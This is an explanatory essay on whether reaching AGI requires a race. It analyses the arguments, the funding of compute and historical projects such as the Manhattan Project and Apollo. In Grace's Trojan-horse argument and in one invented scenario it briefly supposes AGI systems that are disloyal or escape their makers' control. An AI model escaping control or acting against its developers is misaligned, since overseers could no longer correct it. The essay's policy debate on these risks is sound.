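# Does reaching artificial general intelligence require a race?

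## What is a race to AGI, and what would it mean to require one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Frontier developers, the companies or state projects that train the most capable AI models of their time, are trying to build it. Many of the people who run or govern them describe the effort as a race, either between companies or between the United States and China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In September 2026 President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite both statements as signs that a race narrative has taken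 hold in America, and argue against acting on it. But "race" can mean several things, so two people who agree that AGI "requires" one may be making different claims.

### What the winner would win

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in how capable an AI must be to qualify. For Rendall and colleagues, an AGI would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) require more. Their AGI would match the best humans in every cognitive domain, from mathematics to literature, and pursue complex goals over long periods without supervision. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests AI systems for these with cognitive tests like those psychologists give people. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, fell short because it was less versatile than an educated adult,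 though far better at some tasks. Other researchers think AI has already reached AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 article in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors, who call the evidence for human-level intelligence in AI "clear" in their title.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work. Rendall and colleagues compare the possible gap to the one between humans and frogs or fieldmice. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better, and so on. The loop could include hardware as well as software if AI helps to design and manufacture better chips. Sceptics reply that procurement and production take time, however brilliant the ideas. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in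 *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry and was the main reason AI progress had sped up since the summer.

The usual argument for why it matters who reaches AGI first is that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplies the standard definition, meant an advantage that would allow "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AGI might provide such a lead. It would automate most or all labour. Large groups of AGI systems working together would then speed up economic growth and invention, and a state far enough ahead in both could use its lead to gain military superiority.

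The two philosophers doubt that this chain holds, but they identify it as one of four assumptions behind the case for racing. The others are that AGI is feasible soon, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains the advantage, and that somebody else is racing or probably will. Without a current or likely rival, a country might still want AGI early because it could cure diseases, but most of the urgency would disappear.

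### How the idea spread

Researchers were modelling such a contest well before ChatGPT. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, analysed a game between teams that could each finish sooner by skimping on safety. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that both a race and the rhetoric of one carried risks, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, described AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" and called on them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024, writing that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be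 at stake". By 2026 some of the calls to slow down came from inside the companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported in July that employees wanted the US government's help to build the tools for a slowdown, and Amodei asked in September for slower gains in capability.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning separates the story of a race from the fact of one. They granted that the rhetoric reflected real changes. Industry research groups were competing for a limited pool of talented people, and China had announced ambitious goals for global leadership in AI. But the story can also help bring about what it describes. A government that believes its rival is racing may start racing too, and the rival then sees what it had feared. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this point about AGI in particular, where they think racing could become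 a "self-fulfilling prophecy". In a June 2026 anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School, contributors object that the race framing obscures the political and economic realities that shape how AI develops. These arguments don't show that the story is false, but they do mean that confident statements about a race, including those by presidents and chief executives, are weak evidence that a race would have happened without them.

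### What counts as racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define an actor as racing to AGI if the main aim behind its decisions about frontier AI is to speed up its own development and so reach AGI before others. An actor with that aim therefore has reason to prioritize slowing its competitors and avoiding anything that might slow its own work, whether regulation or self-restraint.

Whether an actor is racing depends on its motive, and outward behaviour is limited evidence of that. A company that spends heavily on data centres may want to reach AGI first, or it may simply want to serve more customers next year. Better evidence is what an actor will sacrifice for the lead, such as whether it skips safety checks or turns down profitable sales to keep a technology from a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reason this way when they deny that a race to AGI was under way in 2025. They note that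 researchers still moved freely between leading labs and countries, and that many developers let anyone download their frontier models, which actors intent on winning would probably not allow.

They also hold that a race needs a finish line, which many so-called races lack. Countries compete over economic growth, but "there is no GDP race", because no level of output settles the contest and a country that falls behind this year can catch up later. AGI would be different if it brought a decisive strategic advantage, since the holder could then stop everyone else from catching up. If it brings no such advantage, AI is more like growth. Relative position still matters a great deal, but the laggards can resist the leader, at least jointly, and may draw level in time. Losing is then not terrible enough to make people willing to take large risks to avoid it.

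On this account, countries are racing for an advantage over their rivals, and AGI matters only as a means to it. If Chen and his co-authors are right that human-level AI already exists, it arrived without any country dominating the rest, so reaching that level cannot be the finish line. There may be no fixed threshold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance could depend on the gap between rivals, so that a country with AI at a hypothetical level 30 could overpower one at level 15 but not one that was only slightly behind. A leader would then have to keep widening the gap, and a rival could close it by stealing or copying the leader's models.

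Requiring a finish line is arguably too strict. A company might be desperate to build AGI first for money or glory, without wanting to dominate anyone, and most people would still say it was racing. That ordinary meaning is enough for asking whether AGI depends on a race, so racing here means developing AI with the main aim of reaching AGI before someone else. The size of the prize matters for the separate question of whether racing is wise.

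### People who race and incentives that reward it

Even if everybody is racing, racing may not be in their interest. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, illustrates this with a roomful of chess champions, all playing hard, where every prize goes to the winners at checkers. They are playing chess, but they are not in a chess tournament in the relevant sense, and if they came for the prizes, they are making a mistake. Similarly, many people could be building AI very fast without being in a situation with race incentives, where going faster serves each party's own interest.

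Grace offers a second image to distinguish the two. Several cities are each straining to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies do, because they fear what those enemies would gain from the contents. A horse may hold treasure or hostile soldiers. Grace adds that with AI, people can be fairly confident that the horse contains agents of some sort, but not at all confident that those agents are loyal. A citizen can't tell whether to haul by watching other cities do it, because if the horses are full of soldiers, the city that gets the largest one inside first does worst.

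The image condenses an argument Grace had made in TIME in May 2023. In a classic arms race, both sides spend heavily and neither gains on the other, but a side that stops spending loses, so both are trapped. Either could, at least in theory, get ahead and win. With advanced AI, the winner may be the AI itself, so rushing can be the losing move even for someone who cares only about their own side. How often that is true depends on facts such as how much a slower pace would improve safety.

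This matters most to people who use the race to justify haste. A developer may argue that the contest is so important that it has to move fast even if that does great harm to others, or that trying to coordinate is pointless because its rivals are set on winning no matter what anyone offers them. As Grace points out, both arguments work only if the incentives themselves form a race. If rushing to AGI is bad for whoever does it, the developer is endangering other people for something it should not want. Its rivals also have a selfish reason to hold back, and might do so once they recognized it.

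Grace's distinction leaves open which situation the world is in, and AGI may still be a prize worth racing for. One country's decision to race can also change another's incentives, because the second country may reasonably fear domination more once it has a committed rival.

### Three claims in one

The sentence "AGI requires a race" can express any of these claims:

- The necessity claim: without competition, nobody would reach AGI, or not for a very long time.
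- The inevitability claim: once AGI looks feasible, nobody can prevent a race to build it.
- The best-response claim: a company or country should race because a rival is racing or may do so.

The necessity claim is about what causes technical progress, the inevitability claim is a prediction about people and institutions, and the best-response claim is advice. Each can be true while the other two are false, as some invented cases show.

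Suppose that AGI costs so much that no legislature or board would pay for it except to beat a rival. Two governments recognise this and agree not to fund it, and each can reliably check that the other is keeping the agreement. Both also expect that a hastily built AGI would escape its makers' control, so neither would start building one if the other cheated. In this case, reaching AGI requires a race, but the governments can avoid the race and would be foolish to join it.

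In a hypothetical world, university teams would reach AGI within twenty years without any rivalry, but national pride drives two leaders to race for it, and no treaty or protest can stop them. Each risks ruin and would have done better to stay out and copy the other's results. The claim that a race is inevitable is true in this world, but the claims that AGI requires a race and that racing is in a leader's interest are false.

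Finally, suppose two companies would both prefer to build AGI slowly in a joint project, and that the project would succeed. If one left to race, the other would have to race too or go out of business. But neither has to start, so they can build AGI without a race. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and defects only out of fear that the other will.

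People in the current debate tend to make these claims together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". One reason he gives is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. "Infeasible" is close to the inevitability claim, and the reason about authoritarian states is close to the best-response claim. But Amodei does not hold either claim in full, since the same essay proposes pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve without halting development. Someone can believe that nobody can stop AI and still believe that the leading developers could agree to go slower.

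Game theory terms can also make a race sound inevitable. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. If the label fits, it supports the claim that racing is the best response for a company acting alone. It does not establish that a race is inevitable, because an agreement that the parties can check and enforce changes the payoffs. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They also requested the technical and governance tools for pacing, which suggests they did not think the pressure was irresistible.

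The necessity claim is about competition, which is broader than racing. Companies can compete for customers, investors and staff without trying to reach AGI first. If that kind of competition drove most of the progress, AGI would depend on competition but not on a race.

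## Has competition driven AI progress, and would AGI arrive without it?

Progress in AI comes from computing power, algorithms, data and the skilled people who combine them. Competing companies have paid for much of the recent growth in computing power. Competition has contributed less to algorithms and data, and some of the most important ideas came from people who had no rivals. Without competition, AGI would probably arrive later, and the length of the delay would depend mostly on who else would pay for the computers.

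### Ideas, data and people

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, a plan that confused investors. In a conversation at Stanford, published by McDowell (2026), he recalled that the company had a couple of million dollars and that its program, working only from the pixels on the screen, played the 1970s bat-and-ball game Pong for months without winning a single point before it began to win. The method, deep reinforcement learning, uses a neural network to interpret the screen and rewards to teach the program which moves work. It led to AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Hassabis said that if the company had failed, he would have gone on working on AI "in academia or wherever".

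The transformer matters even more, because nearly all chatbots depend on it. Researchers at Google published this neural-network design in 2017. It lets a model relate every word in a passage to the others at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Hassabis told Cleo Abram in April 2026, on the interview programme Huge Conversations, that he had thought AI might need up to three more breakthroughs before it could handle language and abstract concepts. Transformers with some reinforcement learning turned out to be enough, he said. Google gave the design away, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. If Google had been set on reaching AGI first, it probably would have kept the design from its rivals.

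But openness can also serve competition. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told colleagues in a January 2016 email that sharing all their science was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. He added that it would make sense to be less open as AGI came closer. So competition for researchers may encourage publication while AGI looks remote and discourage it later. Secrecy slows everyone else's work, so any estimate of how much rivalry speeds up algorithmic progress has to subtract that loss.

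Most of the training data came from people who were not thinking about AI. Language models learned from what the public had put on the internet. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over 50 years and placed in a public database. Companies also pay people to rate their models' answers, and competition probably increases this spending.

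Competition for talent mostly moves researchers between companies. Shortly before OpenAI launched in December 2015, co-founder Sam Altman heard that DeepMind would make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000. Fortune (2025) reported that dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had left for Meta and for Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. A bidding war adds few experts in the short run, but over a decade it probably adds more because high pay draws students into the field.

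### How rivalry raised the money

Money mattered less when a university could afford the necessary machines. Sutskever wrote in a July 2017 email, which OpenAI (2024) later published, that until very recently nobody could make many graphics chips work together to speed up a single experiment, so academic labs could do about as much with their computers as industry could. After engineers learned how, he estimated, the smallest cluster of machines that could compete became 10 to 100 times larger.

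By then OpenAI was two years old. Its founders had set it up as a non-profit in 2015 in response to Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. They feared that a single technology giant would monopolise transformative AI, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026). Elon Musk, a co-founder who later sued the company, testified that it began with an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist", Fortune (2026) reported. Altman had explained the motive in an email to Musk in May 2015. He thought humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Fear of a rival therefore led to OpenAI's creation, but Altman did not think that AI depended on it, and Google would have carried on without it.

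Donations could not cover what OpenAI expected AGI to cost. By OpenAI's account, reported by Fortune (2024), Musk gave the non-profit less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. In early 2017, while training an AI to play the video game Dota 2, its researchers concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars. Musk agreed, and in 2018 he emailed the others that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI published these emails to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, so it had a reason to present its turn to profit as unavoidable, but both sides had agreed about the cost.

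*Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) reported testimony from Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that most people at the company had been very sceptical of OpenAI's claims. Microsoft funded OpenAI anyway because it was looking for a way to compete with Google in AI research. This is the best single case of rivalry leading a company to fund progress that might otherwise have come later.

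ChatGPT then spurred Google to act, as Google had spurred OpenAI's founders. According to a January 2023 *New York Times* report carried by the Deccan Herald, Google's chief executive declared a "code red" and called back Page and his co-founder, Sergey Brin, who had left daily work in 2019. The company planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year. Google already had a chatbot that could rival ChatGPT, called LaMDA, but had offered it only to a small number of people. The code red sped up the release of technology that Google had already developed. In December 2025, Altman declared a code red at OpenAI because Google's Gemini was gaining ground, and promised staff a new reasoning model within a week.

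The effect is clearest in computing power. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, tracks how much computing capacity new AI chips add worldwide each quarter. That amount grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since. The timing suggests that ChatGPT set off the surge, but ChatGPT both frightened Google and revealed huge demand for the product, which a company without rivals would have noticed too.

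Over a longer period the acceleration is harder to see. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Epoch AI found that for AI models in general it has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending, and the earliest models on its list came from universities such as Montreal, Toronto and Bonn. So training compute was already growing fast before the present contest. But that growth was much easier to sustain when it started from a handful of chips, because a professor can multiply a small budget by ten with one grant, while it takes a large company or a government to multiply a budget of billions.

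Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion for the full year, up from their January forecast of about $640 billion. In 2017 Sutskever wrote that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware", an amount the four companies now spend every four or five days.

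But those totals are a poor measure of racing, because they include Amazon's warehouses and many data centres that serve paying customers. Epoch AI points out that the top frontier labs have less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the boom is ordinary competition to sell computing and software, which would continue even if no company cared who reached AGI first.

### The slower route Hassabis wanted

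Demis Hassabis has said repeatedly that AI should have developed differently. He led Google DeepMind until August 2026, when the lab underwent a major restructuring after model delays and a string of departures (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). At Stanford in June, he said that with a magic wand he would have built AGI in a research facility, "perhaps like a CERN", the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. The best scientists would criticise one another's ideas and make sure they understood each step before taking the next, and AGI would arrive "maybe 10 years later". He had told Abram in April that the delay would be a decade or even two.

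People would not have to wait that long for the benefits. During the general research, scientists would use parts of it to build specialised systems like AlphaFold to look for cures or new materials. Hassabis says this was DeepMind's plan until chatbots changed the situation. Language proved easier than expected, which gave companies a product they could improve with engineering and money. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that the result was probably "the most ferocious competitive environment" there has ever been.

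Hassabis also sees advantages in the way things went. Progress is faster, and the public can use AI that is only three to six months behind what the labs have, which gives society time to get used to it. Millions of users also find faults that no in-house test would catch.

Hassabis favored a slower approach before OpenAI beat him to market, so his view is hard to dismiss as regret. Weeks before ChatGPT's release, he told an interviewer, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things" (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). His estimate of a ten-to-twenty-year delay deserves less confidence, because the range is wide and he gave no calculation for it. His expectation that the collaborative route would reach AGI carries more weight, because he has 30 years in the field and an insider's view of the contest.

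In June, Hassabis expected AGI in three to five years under current conditions, and by October he expected it in two to three, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report from the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻. Adding ten years to the June forecast would put AGI at around 2040, within the lifetime of most people now alive.

### How much later?

In a simple calculation, the length of such delays depends on how much more effective compute AGI needs and how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles without any new chips. If AGI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best models, the wait in years is the logarithm of 1,000 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Nobody knows the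 true figure, and AGI may also need ideas that more computation won't supply.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to reach 1,000 times | What could produce this growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 | Training compute keeps growing 5 times a year and better algorithms double its effect |
| 3 times | 6.3 | Training budgets stay flat, while chips and algorithms keep improving |
| 1.5 times | 17 | Training budgets stay flat and only chips improve |

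The right-hand column combines Epoch AI's figures with one invented number, the yearly doubling from algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. If budgets stayed flat and algorithms doubled the effect of compute each year, effective compute would grow about threefold a year.

On these numbers, freezing every training budget at today's level would delay AGI by little more than three years. Also cutting the budgets by 90% would add another two years. The delay might be smaller, because even competing developers may be unable to keep up the present pace. Frontier developers have increased their computing power faster than the world has by taking a growing share of it, and that has to stop at some point. If their training compute grew only 2.5 times a year, in line with recent chip sales, and better algorithms still doubled its effect each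 year, AGI would take 4.3 years even if developers kept racing.

One weakness of this argument is that chips and algorithms improve partly because rival companies pay for the improvements. If competition ended, chips got only 20% better each year and algorithms didn't improve, the same thousandfold increase would take 38 years. Someone who thinks that rivalry drives all the inputs can therefore say that AGI would not come "for a very long time" without it. But the history of the transformer and of deep reinforcement learning makes it hard to believe that progress in algorithms depends on rivalry.

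Hassabis's figures fall at the slow end. Adding ten years to three implies growth of about 1.7 times a year, and adding twenty implies about 1.35. Both rates are slower than flat budgets alone would produce if algorithms kept improving, which makes sense because the scientists in Hassabis's imagined laboratory would stop to study what they had built.

Waiting also makes AGI cheaper. In the three-year case, training budgets have to rise about fortyfold. In the 6.3-year case, better chips and algorithms lower the cost so much that the developer who reaches AGI pays no more than a frontier training run costs today. Competition then changes when AGI arrives but not whether it is possible, unless the price stops falling while it is still more than anyone would pay without a rival.

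### Would anyone pay without a rival?

Someone who thinks a race is necessary can accept the arithmetic but deny that the budgets would exist without competition. Donors gave OpenAI about $135 million when it needed billions. Google had billions and a chatbot, but it didn't release the chatbot to the public until a competitor threatened its $149 billion search business. Economists would expect this, because an established company gains less than a newcomer from an invention that may replace its own best product. Microsoft overcame its doubts about OpenAI while it wanted to catch up with Google. On this view, companies will fund prototypes out of curiosity, but only the fear of losing persuades a board to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a technology that may not pay off.

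Recent financial results seem to support this. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, up 114% from a year earlier, according to *Alphabet盘后跌超9%* (罗, 2026), a report in China's *National Business Daily*. More cash went out than came in for the second quarter in a row, and Alphabet still expected to spend much more in 2027. It might have moved more slowly if it had been sure of its position.

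The same accounts also show why a company without rivals would invest. Revenue at Google's cloud business, which rents out computing power and AI, rose 103% to $30.7 billion, with an operating profit of $11.1 billion. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's equivalent, rose 48%. Karan Girotra, a professor at Cornell Tech, told O'Brien that OpenAI was a risky investment in its early years because AI was uncertain, but that putting money into AI is now "traditional investment in something we know works". A monopolist could charge more for the same services and would keep all the profit. It would be in less of a hurry but would have little reason to stop improving a product that sells this well.

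Scientific interest could be enough to fund AGI if it cost less. In *Demis Hassabis* (Nobel Prize Outreach, 2024), an interview from when he won a share of the Nobel Prize, Hassabis discussed the cost of big scientific questions and asked, "why not tap into private sector" to pay for them. Private funding of that kind doesn't need a race. Governments have also paid for very expensive science, though some of the most famous projects, such as Apollo, had a rival to beat. If Sutskever's $10 billion figure had been right, several governments could have afforded to build AGI out of curiosity. The figure was far too low for the approach the companies have taken, but that approach is expensive partly because they are in a hurry.

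A lot therefore depends on when the competition disappears. If there had been none since 2010, Microsoft might never have backed OpenAI, Google might have kept its chatbot in the lab for years, and the proof that people would pay for AI would have come much later. If it disappeared now, that proof would remain, along with the published research and the data centres. It is fairly plausible that the speed of the past ten years required competition, but the case that reaching AGI from here requires it is much weaker.

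The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 gives the first evidence of what investors will pay for. On 22 October the Nasdaq Composite, an index full of technology companies, had its steepest one-day drop since June, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). By 5 November it was about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Investors were not rejecting AI as such. Alphabet lost 9% in after-hours trading on 28 October, but it had also missed revenue and profit forecasts. Microsoft gained almost 3% that evening after reporting faster growth at Azure and lower capital spending than analysts had expected. Oracle, a software company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres, rose as much as 13% the same day when it said that its capital spending would fall in its 2029 financial year and set a limit on further financing.

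Those reactions suggest that fear of losing is not enough to raise the money. Shareholders rewarded companies for showing how AI would make money and punished one whose spending had outrun its income. By the end of October, the big companies had barely changed their spending plans. Meta raised the bottom of its forecast by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its own by the same amount only because suppliers were late. But they made those forecasts before the worst of the fall, and Epoch AI estimates that AI investment is already close to $1 trillion a year, so speeding it up further would take dramatic economic changes. If investors stopped believing in the profits, companies that depend on outside money would have to slow down however much they feared their rivals, and those that can fund themselves, as Google mostly can, would set the pace.

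## Were other large technologies built without a race?

Governments have often had to decide whether to fund an expensive technology before anyone knew it would work. Fear of a rival persuaded them to fund the atomic bomb and the Moon landings. That fear had little to do with the start of the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, or of ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in France. It played a small part in the founding of CERN.

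| Project | Did rivalry start it? | Did rivalry speed it up? | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | Yes | Yes, by years | Probably, but later and against some other enemy |
| Apollo, 1961–72 | Yes | Yes, up to a limit | Perhaps, decades later |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | No | By two years at most | Yes |
| CERN, from 1954 | Partly | A little | Yes |
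| ITER, proposed in 1985 | No | No | It is still unfinished |

### The bomb and its missing rival

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that a neutron can split a uranium atom, and published the result almost at once. Physicists in several countries soon saw that the discovery might lead to a bomb. In Britain, the refugees Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out in 1940 how such a bomb could work. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes Frisch's later explanation for not dropping the idea: "very probably some German scientists had had the same idea".

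The United States was slower to act on the same fear. For three years a badly run committee oversaw the work and spent only $15 million. From September 1942 the project had top priority and a very able manager, General Leslie Groves, and over the next three years it spent more than 100 times as much. Its spending peaked in 1944 at 0.4% of American GDP.

Germany was not competing to build an atomic bomb. Its leaders decided against a crash programme in June 1942 because their experts thought a bomb would take three to four years and come too late for the war, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022). Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, argue that a German bomb programme never even started. Nobody in Germany worked out how a bomb would function, the way Frisch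 and Peierls had, so officials had no basis for a decision. The whole uranium project cost about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate.

The Allies had some evidence at the time that Germany had no crash programme to build an atomic bomb. German physicists kept publishing papers on other subjects, which they would hardly have had time to do during such a programme. Peierls read their journals for the first few years of the war and found the results "reassuring". But the papers could have been a deception, and Ord thinks racing was reasonable given what the Allies knew.

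That defence no longer applied by the end of 1944, but the work continued. In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls joining the project to deter Hitler, then hearing Groves remark over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear that Germany had no bomb, Rotblat resigned and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Other scientists had come for the same reason but stayed. Most often they told Rotblat that they wanted to see whether the theory worked. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Popp and colleagues add that by 1944 the project had grown so large that stopping it was out of the question.

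Somebody would probably have built a bomb eventually. All five major powers began work on nuclear reactors before they knew that reactors could make bomb material. But the Soviet project had only about 20 scientists in 1943 and relied heavily on secrets stolen from the Americans. A later bomb would have been cheaper. Separating uranium took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget, and after the war small teams perfected a centrifuge that did it about 50 times more efficiently, Ord reports. But a bomb is useful only against an enemy, so it is hard to imagine any government paying for one in a world without rivals, whereas AGI would have many uses in such a world.

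### Apollo

President Kennedy wanted a contest that America could win. After the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, Kennedy asked his vice-president whether any space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win". NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* describes a recorded conversation from the following year in which he told the agency's head, "I'm not that interested in space", and said that the Soviet Union had made it "a test of the system".

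At that time the Soviet Union had no plan to land on the Moon and did not believe that the Americans were serious. Kennedy's announcement helped to create the race. The chief Soviet rocket designer, Sergei Korolev, used it to lobby for money and won backing for a landing only in 1963, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the U.S. and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025).

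American experts had made a similar mistake with missiles. In the late 1950s they pressed for a rapid build-up because they believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty.

Kennedy also tried to get out of the Moon race. He proposed a joint landing to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in June 1961 and again at the United Nations in September 1963. Smithsonian magazine reports that Khrushchev and his son, a rocket engineer, agreed in private that a joint mission would save money and protect Soviet prestige. Kennedy died two months after the second offer, and the joint landing never happened.

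Apollo cost $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, although people often say that funding fell once America had won. Such projects usually cost most while engineers are developing the hardware. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the lunar missions, also mentions that President Johnson's social programmes and the Vietnam War competed for funds. Winning did remove the main reason to return, and the last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972.

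Even during the race, extra money could speed up the work only so much. The lunar module, which carried astronauts to the Moon's surface, was not ready until the summer of 1969. According to NASA's account, more funding would not have changed this, because the designers had basic technical problems to solve.

NASA's current Moon programme, Artemis, has gone more slowly than Apollo. Dreier (2026) calculates in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* that Artemis has received about $6 billion a year since 2017, while Apollo's funding reached $42 billion a year in today's money. If Artemis lands astronauts in 2028 as planned, it will have taken 11 years, compared with Apollo's eight, and cost a little over a third as much. But its engineers could learn from Apollo, and China's plan to land by 2030 gives America a rival again. The long gap between the programmes is better evidence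 of what happens without a race. In 2010 President Obama cancelled an earlier attempt to return, and nobody has walked on the Moon for more than half a century. The claim that a race is necessary therefore fits Apollo fairly well.

### Genomes, particles and fusion

The Human Genome Project allows a comparison of progress before and after a serious competitor appeared. The public project began in 1990 and had the task largely to itself until 1998, according to Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone*. Its leaders revised their first five-year plan in 1993 because progress had been unexpectedly fast, according to the Human Genome Project Information Archive's *Research Goals*.

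In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced that a new company, later named Celera, would sequence the human genome in three years, four years before the public project was due to finish. The company would sell access to its database and patent genes. Scientists on the public side insisted that this was not a race. Within months they promised a working draft by the end of 2001, as The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* reported. They also asked for more money and prioritized a rough draft over a finished sequence, according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003.

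Celera may not be the only reason for the new deadline. The Human Genome Project Information Archive attributes the 1998 expansion to successful pilot studies that began in 1996, though the archive is run by the project, which has an obvious reason to prefer that explanation. Even if Celera's challenge accounts for the whole gain, it shortened the project by only two years, from fifteen to thirteen.

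Twelve European states founded CERN as a joint project in 1954, partly to stop their physicists leaving for America. Its members approved the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring in which particles collide, in 1994. They built it for roughly 5 billion Swiss francs, switched it on in 2008 and used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012. America had begun a bigger collider of its own, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion.

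ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, is a less encouraging example. The American and Soviet leaders endorsed the idea in 1985. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed an agreement to build it in 2006, expecting it to cost about €5 billion and start up in 2016. In 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034, and estimates of the cost have passed €20 billion. The lack of a rival may be one cause of the delay and the higher cost, but each partner also insists on making parts at home, and fusion is very hard.

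These projects cost far less than Apollo. The public genome project had a budget of about $3 billion. The best counterexample is the International Space Station, which the former rivals in the space race built with Europe, Japan and Canada for about $150 billion. So governments can spend very large sums on a joint project, but they seldom have.

### Technologies that people left alone

A large payoff does not guarantee that anyone will pursue a technology. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Alexander Fleming had noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939 (Grace, 2022, *Let's think about slowing down AI*).

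People have also held back on purpose. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, describes many examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nobody built the bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. A longer list by Maas has about 160 candidates. Many need more study, and some look doubtful. For example, Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol engines, but the electric cars also had much worse batteries. Still, people probably underestimate how common restraint is, because they forget the weapons that nobody built.

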